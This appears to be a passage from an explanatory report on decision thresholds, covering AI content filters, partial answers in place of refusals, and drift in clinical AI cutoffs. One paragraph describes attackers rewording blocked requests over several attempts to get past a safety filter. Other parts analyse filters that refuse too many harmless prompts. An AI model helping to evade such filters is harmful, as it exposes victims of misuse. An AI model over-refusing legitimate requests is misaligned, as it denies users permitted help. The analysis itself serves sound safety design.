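Messoudi and Mansar tested both on 850 prompts from the moderation dataset WildGuardMix, using Jev, a model that outputs a decision score instead of text. Jev was fairly well calibrated on this dataset. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

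| Rule | Harmless prompts allowed (of 473) | Harmful prompts allowed (of 377) | Harmful share of allowed prompts | Net benefit at a 15% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff of 15% | 325 | 11 | 3.3% | **0.400** |
| Budget of 15% | 458 | 67 | 12.8% | 0.362 |

The budget leads to a looser cutoff, which lets through 133 more harmless prompts and 56 more harmful ones. That is an improvement only if letting through a harmful prompt is less than 2.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, but a 15% threshold implies that it is 5.7 times as bad. Messoudi and Mansar call the 15% cutoff unnecessarily restrictive, which is true for someone who wants to use up the budget but not for someone who considers letting through a harmful prompt 5.7 times as bad.

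Budgets also depend on the base rate in an odd way. If 1% of messages are harmful, a system with a 5% budget can allow every message. A platform that attracted more harmless traffic could let through more harmful messages without exceeding its budget. A budget suits a developer who has to meet a limit in a contract or regulation, but it should not replace a judgement about the two harms.

The statistical part of the method is useful with either rule. Messoudi and Mansar choose the cutoff with Learn Then Test, a procedure that tries candidate cutoffs in a fixed order on labelled cases and counts the harmful items each would allow. It accepts a cutoff only if there would be at most a 10% chance of a count that low when the true share is over the budget, and it stops at the first cutoff that fails. On new data, cutoffs chosen this way exceeded the budget in 7.8% of the settings the researchers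 could score, compared with 51.7% for cutoffs picked just because they met the budget on the labelled cases.

However, the procedure often finds no acceptable cutoff, in which case the system blocks everything. With a 5% budget, this happened in 37 of 47 combinations of model and dataset. Strict budgets also need a lot of data. Even if none of the allowed items in the labelled sample is harmful, a 5% budget requires 45 allowed items and a 0.1% budget about 2,300.

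### Objections to the transfer from medicine

Developers rarely know what share of requests is harmful, and attackers can change it. The threshold does not depend on that share, and a developer can calculate net benefit for a range of shares to see whether the decision changes. Attackers who adapt are harder to deal with. Someone whose request is blocked can reword it, whereas a disease does not change its symptoms to avoid diagnosis. If gpt-5.4-mini had an independent 80.6% chance of catching each attempt, an attacker with five attempts would get at least one through 66% of the time. Developers should therefore count misses per attacker as well as per message, which requires linking requests from the same account.

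Verifying users gives a developer better information about who is asking. Anthropic, for example, offers qualifying security professionals filters that block less. Suppose a developer blocks a request when the probability of misuse exceeds 1%, and that 5% of anonymous users but only 0.1% of verified users would misuse the answer. The developer would then block anonymous users and help verified ones, while using the same ratio of harms for both. Verification also lets honest defenders prove claims that the students could only assert.

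A second difference from medicine is that outcomes mostly stay hidden. Hospitals can usually find out who had an emergency, but a developer who blocks a request never learns what the person would have done with the answer. Benchmarks use labels instead of outcomes. Hu had two other models relabel 150 items, and they mostly agreed with the existing labels, but this agreement only confirms that the items fit a written definition of harmful content. The best way to handle this is to make "breaks the policy" the condition, have experts check random samples of both blocked and allowed requests, and include the uncertainty about consequences in the cost ratio. If one in 50 policy-breaking answers leads to an attack, the expected damage from a miss is a fiftieth of the damage from an attack.

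Misuse varies in severity far more than the harms in most clinical decisions do. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes most of the harm. Suppose 99 in 100 misuses are 10 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, and the last is 100,000 times as bad. A single threshold based on the average of these ratios would be roughly 90 times too strict for the ordinary cases and 100 times too lax for the extreme one. Separate thresholds help here too, if the developer can tell the categories apart. Anthropic has distinguished cyber requests with almost no legitimate use, such as writing ransomware, from dual-use requests, which defenders can apply to have allowed. For help with weapons capable of mass casualties, the company uses a fixed rule, which avoids the need to verify an extreme ratio.

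Finally, the people at risk have usually had no say. A patient bears both the benefit and the harm of treatment, whereas a filter's false positives fall mainly on users and its false negatives on the victims of misuse. A survey of users would therefore tend to set the threshold too high. The company also has its own interests, and *Claude's Constitution* counts legal and reputational harm to Anthropic as a reason against answering. Almost anyone can be the victim of a cyberattack, so a developer could survey a random sample of the public, as the Finnish researchers did about passenger screening, but tell respondents about both kinds of error. This works less well for abuse aimed at a small minority, whose answers would barely affect the average. A separate limit on the harm to that group would protect it better.

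### Partial answers instead of refusals

Some requests call for a response between a full answer and a refusal. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) points out that people who mention suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to harm themselves. A model can withhold dangerous information and keep talking to them.

OpenAI trains its models to give such intermediate responses. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which the company first used in GPT-5. The model learns to choose among a direct answer, a general answer without operational detail (a "safe completion"), and a refusal that suggests alternatives.

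Allowing a partial answer changes the thresholds in the same way as allowing the model to defer to a nurse. Suppose a full answer is worth 1 to a legitimate user and does damage of 99 if an attacker gets it. If the model can only answer fully or refuse, it should refuse when the chance of misuse is above 1%. Now add a partial answer that keeps 60% of the value and 5% of the damage. It is the best response when the chance of misuse is between 0.4% and 10.8%. Many legitimate users whom the model would have refused now get something useful, and some attackers who would have got a full answer get only a partial one.

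During training, Yuan and colleagues score each response for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiply the two:

reward = helpfulness × safety

This formula contains an implicit trade-off. Suppose a full answer would earn 1 if it complies with the policy and 0 if it is a severe violation, while a partial answer is certain to earn 0.6. The full answer has the higher expected reward unless the chance of a violation is above 40%, which corresponds to a cost ratio of only 1.5. The threshold depends on the reward for the alternative, and would be 10% if the partial answer earned 0.9. Milder violations lose less, but since no response can score below zero, a catastrophic answer earns the same as any other severe violation. A developer who wanted a ratio of 99 would need a negative reward, like the penalties for wrong answers in confidence tests.

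Safe-completion training nevertheless did well in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI trained two versions of a model that differed only in the safety method, and outside reviewers compared their responses to prompts about illicit behaviour. The reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Its failures also tended to be less severe, although automated grading found it slightly less safe on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour. GPT-5 showed larger gains over the refusal-trained o3, but those models differ in many other ways.

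### Which parts of the method survive

The threshold formula and the comparison with the two default strategies both work outside medicine. The comparison showed that some filters were worse than having no filter. Both methods are most useful for a narrow type of request. For malware analysis, for example, a developer could have experts label a sample of requests, estimate both error rates, and plot net benefit over plausible shares of attackers among requesters and several cost ratios. If one policy has the highest net benefit across all these values, the developer can adopt it without settling on one share or ratio.

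A single net-benefit figure for a general-purpose filter is much less informative than one for a narrower filter, because it combines harms as different as insults and help with weapons, and depends on a mix of requests that attackers can change. Preferences are also harder to obtain than in a clinic, since the developer has to consult people who may never use the product. For rare, potentially catastrophic requests, a fixed rule is more practical than a calculated threshold. For the many requests between harmless and catastrophic, developers should calculate the value of a partial answer before they debate where to set the refusal threshold.

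## How the trade-off drifts after deployment

After a hospital builds an agreed harm ratio into its assistant and confirms that the assistant follows it, the assistant may later apply a different ratio, or it may stay the same while patients and staff come to want a different one. Both changes are called **threshold drift**. The examples here return to the emergency assistant with a cutoff of 10%, which treats a missed emergency as 9 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

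### Four explanations for one complaint

Suppose the emergency department complains that too many of the people the assistant sends in have nothing seriously wrong. At installation, the assistant sent in 260 of every 1,000 callers, and 80 of those 260 had an emergency. The table shows four things that could have changed since then, with invented figures per 1,000 callers.

| What changed | Emergencies sent in | Unnecessary trips | Share with an emergency | What the hospital should do |
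|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (at installation) | 80 | 180 | 31% | |
| **Population:** 100 callers with a 12% risk replace 100 with trivial symptoms | 92 | 268 | 26% | Keep the cutoff |
| **Calibration:** the assistant now overestimates the risk | 67 | 193 | 26% | Recalibrate |
| **System:** a new version sends people in from a risk of about 7% | 85 | 240 | 26% | Retest and correct the new version |
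| **Preferences:** the department has lost beds, so each unnecessary trip does more harm | 80 | 180 | 31% | Ask people again |

If only the population has changed, the assistant still applies the agreed trade-off. The new callers have a 12% risk, and the hospital decided that anyone above 10% should come in. Raising the cutoff to reduce trips would leave at home people the hospital wants to see. If the calibration has changed, the cutoff no longer matches the risk the hospital chose, so staff need to correct the probabilities or find a new cutoff from reviewed cases. Only a change in preferences calls for a new survey, because staff cannot tell from callers' outcomes how people now weigh the two errors.

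Staff can check which change they are dealing with. They can count the emergencies among callers with scores close to 10%, and if about one in ten had an emergency, the calibration has held. They can also run the revealed-preference test on the old and new versions, with the same test cases, to see whether an update moved the trade-off. If neither check finds a fault, they should ask the people who set the ratio whether they still want it.

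*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of an expert group hosted by the UK's medicines regulator. The group classifies drift by whether there is a change in the model's inputs, in how common the condition is, or in the relation between the inputs and the condition. It notes that a change in inputs can alter how many people exceed a treatment threshold even if the model stays well calibrated, as happens with the new callers here. The classification includes deliberate changes to the cutoff but has no separate category for a change in what people want.

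### A fixed cutoff with a moving trade-off

A loss of calibration is easy to miss because the cutoff in the settings stays at 10%. Suppose the true odds of an emergency fall to half of what the assistant predicts. A score of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, so the true odds are now 1 to 18, a risk of 1/19, or 5.3%. The assistant therefore sends in everyone with a true risk of at least 5.3%. That threshold suits someone who considers a missed emergency 18 times as bad as an unnecessary trip, but the hospital agreed on 9 times.

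In general, if the true odds are k times the predicted odds, the system applies the agreed ratio divided by k. The hospital can recalibrate the probabilities, or it can restore the agreed threshold p_t by moving the cutoff to

p_t / (p_t + k × (1 − p_t))

With k at one half, the new cutoff is 18.2%. The fault affects callers who score between 10% and 18.2%. If 100 of them have an average real risk of 7%, sending them in catches 7 emergencies and causes 93 unnecessary trips. At the agreed ratio of 9, catching 7 emergencies justifies only 63 unnecessary trips, so the hospital loses the equivalent of 30 trips. If the true odds had doubled instead, the assistant would apply a ratio of 4.5 and leave callers at home with a real risk of up to 18.2%.

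Halving everyone's odds does not change their order, so the AUC stays the same. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of seven models for acute kidney injury that continued to rank patients well over nine years while their probabilities drifted away from the outcomes.

A change in the population can cause such a fault if the model's inputs do not capture it. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, used in one where 20% do. Suppose patients with sepsis look the same in both hospitals, and so do patients without it. Then every patient's true odds of sepsis in the second hospital are 2.25 times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 10% corresponds to a true risk of 20%, so a 10% cutoff applies a ratio of 4 instead of 9.

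Changes to equipment can also distort the probabilities. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening in which a software update to the mammography machines subtly changed the images. The recall rate tripled, even though the AI stayed the same.

A vendor may change a language model without changing the product's name. Guan and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 gave a different answer to 25.5% of radiology exam questions when researchers repeated them several months later. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between answers, which the researchers could have measured by asking each question several times on both dates.

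### New thresholds for statins

American doctors decide whom to offer statins partly by the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. For more than a decade, they calculated this risk with the Pooled Cohort Equations and generally used a threshold of 7.5%. The equations overestimate today's risk by 40% to 80%, according to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026). An estimated risk of 7.5% therefore corresponds to a real risk of about 4.2% to 5.4%.

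In March 2026, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association published a guideline that adopted the newer PREVENT equations and lowered the treatment thresholds. Under the new rules, as Khan and Eaton summarise them in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, doctors should recommend drug treatment from a ten-year risk of 5% and may reasonably offer it from 3% after discussing it with the patient.

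Spitz and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping the 7.5% threshold with the new equations would have made about 14.3 million fewer adults eligible. Whether that would have been right depends on what the people who chose 7.5% meant by it. If they meant a real risk of 7.5%, doctors had been prescribing too readily for years. If they chose it because the patients above it seemed worth treating, the threshold should fall with the estimates. The new 5% threshold fits the second interpretation because it is within the range of real risks at which doctors were already prescribing.

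Guideline Central's *Dyslipidemia 2026* (2026), a pocket edition of the guideline, gives three reasons for the new thresholds:

- The new equations give estimates 40% to 50% lower than the old ones.
- About as many adults exceed 3% on the new equations as exceeded 5% on the old ones.
- In trials, the benefit of statins outweighed the potential harm when the ten-year risk was at least 3%.

Lower risk estimates are a reason to recalibrate, and matching the old numbers keeps the amount of treatment steady, but only trial evidence compares benefit with harm. Guideline Central shows the calculation. A moderate-intensity statin reduces risk by 35% and causes one new case of diabetes for every 100 people who take it for ten years. If p is a person's ten-year risk without treatment, the two effects balance when 0.35 × p = 1/100, so p is about 2.9%. A high-intensity statin reduces risk by 45% but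 causes one case of diabetes for every 33 people, so the effects balance near 7%.

This is Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula for preventive treatment with the preference weight set to 1, so a new diagnosis of diabetes counts as much as a heart attack or stroke. Someone who considers diabetes a fifth as bad would have a threshold of 0.6% for the moderate dose. Almost everyone who develops diabetes on a statin was already close to the diagnosis, which is a reason for a weight below 1. The calculation also leaves out the nuisance of taking a pill every day, which is a reason for a higher threshold. Patients would have to judge how bad diabetes and the daily pill would be for them.

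Under the guideline, doctors also consider longer-term risk. A statin is now reasonable for people aged 30 to 59 with a low ten-year risk if their 30-year risk is at least 10%. Nearly 25 million more adults are now eligible, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), and the largest increase was among middle-aged people with a low ten-year risk but a raised 30-year risk. Spitz and colleagues, using a smaller sample, found that the eligible share rose from 39.8% to 54.3%. This part of the expansion comes from a decision to give weight to harm that may be decades away, and recalibration cannot justify it.

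*Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* applied the guideline's new equations and thresholds to 6,098 adults with a median follow-up of ten years. Among those who would lose their statin recommendation, 4.9% had a heart attack, stroke or similar event during follow-up. That is almost exactly the risk at which the guideline now recommends treatment. Their untreated risk may have been higher, since some of them could have taken statins during those years.

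### Cutoffs changed in use

In the Capital Region of Denmark, two radiologists read every screening mammogram until November 2021. The region then introduced an AI system that scores each examination, and only one radiologist read those with a score of 5 or less. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* reports that the region raised this cutoff to 7 on May 3, 2022. According to slides by Vejborg (2026), AI became the first reader for the whole low-risk group on the same day, so the change looks like a planned extension after a cautious start.

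With the higher cutoff, the share of women recalled for more tests fell from 2.69% to 2.26%, and the share recalled needlessly fell from 1.82% to 1.47%, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2024). But among women with invasive cancer, the share whose cancer had not reached the lymph nodes fell from 85.5% to 70.2%. The researchers suggest that small numbers and monthly variation may explain this. These figures cannot show whether the new cutoff was an improvement, because that depends on how many cancers the single readers missed. Some of those would appear only at the next screening, two years later.

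Staff sometimes respond by turning a system off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. EHRIntelligence reports that in a later study of several health systems, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% around the first COVID-19 cases, although the hospitals had fewer patients. More patients may have been at risk of sepsis, or the model may have mistaken COVID-19 for it. The nurses may also have had less time for each alert. The number of alerts alone is not enough to tell which of these explanations apply.

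Sometimes the preference changes for only one patient. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* reviewed the 25 people who generated the most alerts in a home-monitoring programme. For three of them, staff could adjust the alert thresholds for medical reasons, such as accepting a higher blood pressure in someone who tolerated the drugs badly. Raising everyone's systolic threshold by 10 mmHg would have cut the alerts by 54%, but it would also have changed the trade-off for patients who had no such reason.

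### Tracking net benefit at the agreed threshold

A hospital can monitor its assistant by regularly calculating net benefit with the same agreed exchange weight, which is 1/9 for the changes in the first table. Net benefit is 0.060 at installation. It rises to 0.062 after the change in population, but falls to 0.046 after the loss of calibration and to 0.058 after the system update. The share of people with an emergency is 26% in all three cases, so tracking that share alone would miss these differences. After the department loses beds, net benefit is still 0.060 under the old weight, but it is 0.035 if people now consider a missed emergency only 4 times as bad as an unnecessary trip.

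Net benefit also falls when emergencies become rarer, because even a perfect assistant's net benefit cannot exceed their prevalence. The hospital should therefore also check calibration near the cutoff, which takes many cases. It needs outcomes for about 270 callers with scores around 10% to have an 80% chance of detecting that their real risk is only 5.3%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At 50 such callers a month, that takes more than five months.

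Some outcomes also take a long time to appear. A hospital can learn within days whether a caller had an emergency, but the effect of a statin may take ten years to show. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend setting a warning level and a higher action level in advance, then revising them as the consequences of drift become clearer. While they wait for outcomes, staff can watch figures that are available immediately, such as the share of callers above the cutoff. If one of these figures jumps suddenly, staff know to start looking for the cause.

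Few manufacturers plan for any of this. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after deployment. They want manufacturers and hospitals to replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates. One group of tests looks for changes in the data. Another looks for a loss of performance greater than a tolerance τ, chosen in advance:

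performance at deployment − performance now > τ

The hospital needs both because the data can change without harming decisions, as when the callers with a 12% risk arrive, and the assistant can lose calibration while callers describe the same symptoms as before. Dolin and colleagues let the user choose the performance measure. If that measure is net benefit, a τ of 0.005 means a loss equivalent to catching five fewer emergencies per 1,000 callers.

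A monitoring test can raise a false alarm, which wastes staff time on an investigation, or miss a drift, which exposes callers to the wrong trade-off. The customary 5% limit on false alarms does not depend on how bad each error is. A hospital whose assistant handles possible heart attacks might prefer more frequent investigations if they catch real faults sooner. Staff also should not wait for a statistically significant result before correcting an obvious fault, for the reasons Vickers and colleagues give against significance tests in treatment decisions. Dolin and colleagues limit their proposal to predictive models, so it does not cover assistants that answer in free text.

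### When acting on a prediction prevents the outcome

A system's success can make it look miscalibrated. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) considers a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital within 30 days. Doctors can give high-risk patients an early follow-up appointment, which may prevent the return.

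Suppose 100 patients each have a 20% risk of returning to hospital without a follow-up appointment, and all of them get an appointment, which halves the risk. Ten patients return instead of 20, so the model's predictions appear to be twice as high as they should be. If the hospital recalibrated the model on these outcomes, similar patients would get a score of 10%, and some would lose the appointments that were keeping them out of hospital. The hospital cannot distinguish the effect of the appointments from a real loss of calibration by comparing predictions with outcomes.

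The emergency assistant has a related problem. Doctors can still identify an emergency in callers who go to the emergency department, but they may never examine those who stay at home, so some missed emergencies go unrecorded. This is called verification bias, and the hospital can reduce it by following up a random sample of the callers who stay at home.

Feng and colleagues compare six monitoring procedures, which combine three checks with two sources of data. The checks are:

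- **Averages:** among patients whom the model expects to return, the share who do stays above a set level, and so does the share who stay well among those whom it expects to stay well.
- **Subgroups:** both shares stay above set levels in every group that the hospital has named in advance.
- **Overconfidence:** the predicted risk is not more extreme than the real risk by more than a set tolerance, for any kind of patient.

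The data come either from ordinary practice, where doctors choose who gets follow-up, or from a trial that assigns follow-up at random. For averages and subgroups, the procedures correct the bias by giving more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for their type. If one in ten patients of a given type goes without follow-up, each of them counts ten times when estimating what happens without it. This fails if every patient of that type gets follow-up, which is more likely when the model is accurate. With data from ordinary practice, the hospital also needs an initial period to learn how doctors choose.

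The overconfidence check doesn't require the weights or the initial period. The model predicts each patient's risk with follow-up and without it, and the check compares the patient's outcome with the prediction for the option they received.

In the simulations, the real risk rose suddenly after the 500th patient. Feng and colleagues varied the size of the rise, the patients it affected and whether it occurred with or without follow-up, across 12 settings. A monitor that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest to detect the rise when it affected the whole population, but among the slowest in some other settings. It was fastest partly because use of the model had already lowered one of the shares it tracked.

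Of the corrected procedures, those using the overconfidence check were consistently the most likely to detect the change. Assigning follow-up at random helped when the risk rose for patients with follow-up, but it slowed detection when the risk rose for patients without follow-up, who were more common in ordinary practice. Feng and colleagues conclude that the overconfidence check on data from ordinary practice is a reasonable choice for this model.

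A hospital with a low threshold would have to adapt the check, which defines "extreme" relative to 50%. For a score of 10%, the check tests only whether the real risk is higher. It would therefore miss callers with a score of 10% and a real risk of 5.3%, and could detect the fault only through callers who scored above 50%. Replacing 50% with the hospital's own threshold would correct this for scores just above that threshold. The check also assumes that the records include everything that affects both the doctors' choices and the outcomes, which the hospital cannot verify from the data.

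### Measuring the effect of a change locally

An update that helped at one hospital may do harm at another. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, studies a correction to AI systems that search medical records, which improved the search results in 6 of 13 configurations and worsened them in 7. Mikkelsen applies the threshold formula to search systems instead of patients. The threshold is then the share of systems the correction must help for installing it everywhere to be worthwhile. It was 50%, because the average benefit and harm were almost the same size and the cost of installation was too small to affect the result.

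The calculation assumes that an improvement in search results helps patients as much as an equal decline hurts them. If the improvement helps only a quarter as much as the decline hurts, the threshold rises to 80%. If it helps four times as much, the threshold falls to 20%. Mikkelsen calls for clinical evidence on this ratio, but the ratio also depends on how people value the outcomes.

A hospital has to test the correction on its own documents, because it cannot look up whether the correction would help its system. Mikkelsen reviewed 55 published systems and found that nobody had tested the correction on any of them. With one model, the correction improved searches of short extracts but worsened searches of whole notes.

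With samples of 10 documents, the test labelled a harmful correction as helpful about two-thirds of the time, compared with less than 3% of the time with 75 documents. This doesn't show that 75 is a safe minimum everywhere, because the study used the same documents to fit and judge the correction, and the larger samples overlapped more with the 100 documents that defined the right answer. The study also measured how high the relevant document appeared in the results, not what happened to patients.

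For a new version of the emergency assistant, the hospital would similarly need error counts from its own callers and its own ratio of how harmful one type of error is compared with the other. A vendor's average results cannot replace either.

### Change control plans

In the United States, a manufacturer can get future changes to a medical AI system authorised in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Rotalinti and colleagues explain that the plan sets out the intended changes and how the manufacturer will validate them and reverse any update that makes performance worse. The manufacturer is mainly responsible for monitoring. Changing the cutoff can greatly affect safety, so a manufacturer that expects to adjust it should include this in the plan.

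Listing a range of permitted cutoffs would not protect the agreed trade-off. If the true odds are now half the predicted odds, moving the cutoff from 10% to 18.2% restores the ratio of 9. If the probabilities are still accurate, the same move reduces the ratio to 4.5. A better plan would specify the agreed ratio and let the manufacturer move the cutoff when local data show that the ratio has drifted. Changing the agreed ratio would require a new decision by the people whose values it represents. The manufacturer should also tell hospitals whenever it moves the cutoff, or they will see an unexplained jump in their monitoring data.

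### When to ask people again

Feng and colleagues tested alarms for failing models, but only in simulations. Nobody seems to have tested rules for when to ask people about the cost ratio again, so the triggers in this table are proposals.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A treatment becomes safer or more effective | Recalculate the threshold if people's weights for the outcomes are on record; otherwise ask again |
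| The hospital gains or loses capacity | Explain what an unnecessary trip now costs other patients, then ask again |
| A guideline changes its threshold | Find out why; ask again if the change reflects a new judgement about harms |
| A new option appears, such as a nurse line | Ask how bad the new option is compared with an unnecessary trip, then recalculate |
| Staff often override the system or switch it off | Check the calibration and any recent updates first, then ask again |
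| The system starts serving different people | Ask the new groups |
| Two years pass without any other trigger | Ask a small sample |

Suppose a new moderate-intensity statin caused one case of diabetes per 200 people instead of one per 100. The threshold at which benefit and harm balance would fall from 2.9% to 1.4%, even if nobody changed their mind about how bad diabetes is. A hospital can recalculate the threshold without a new survey if it has recorded how people weigh diabetes against a heart attack. If it recorded only the threshold, it has to ask them again.

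Hospitals could test these triggers by asking the same people for their ratio every six months and recording what happened in between. If answers change more after a loss of beds than in quiet periods, capacity is a useful trigger. Hospitals would also need to know how much answers vary when nothing relevant has changed.
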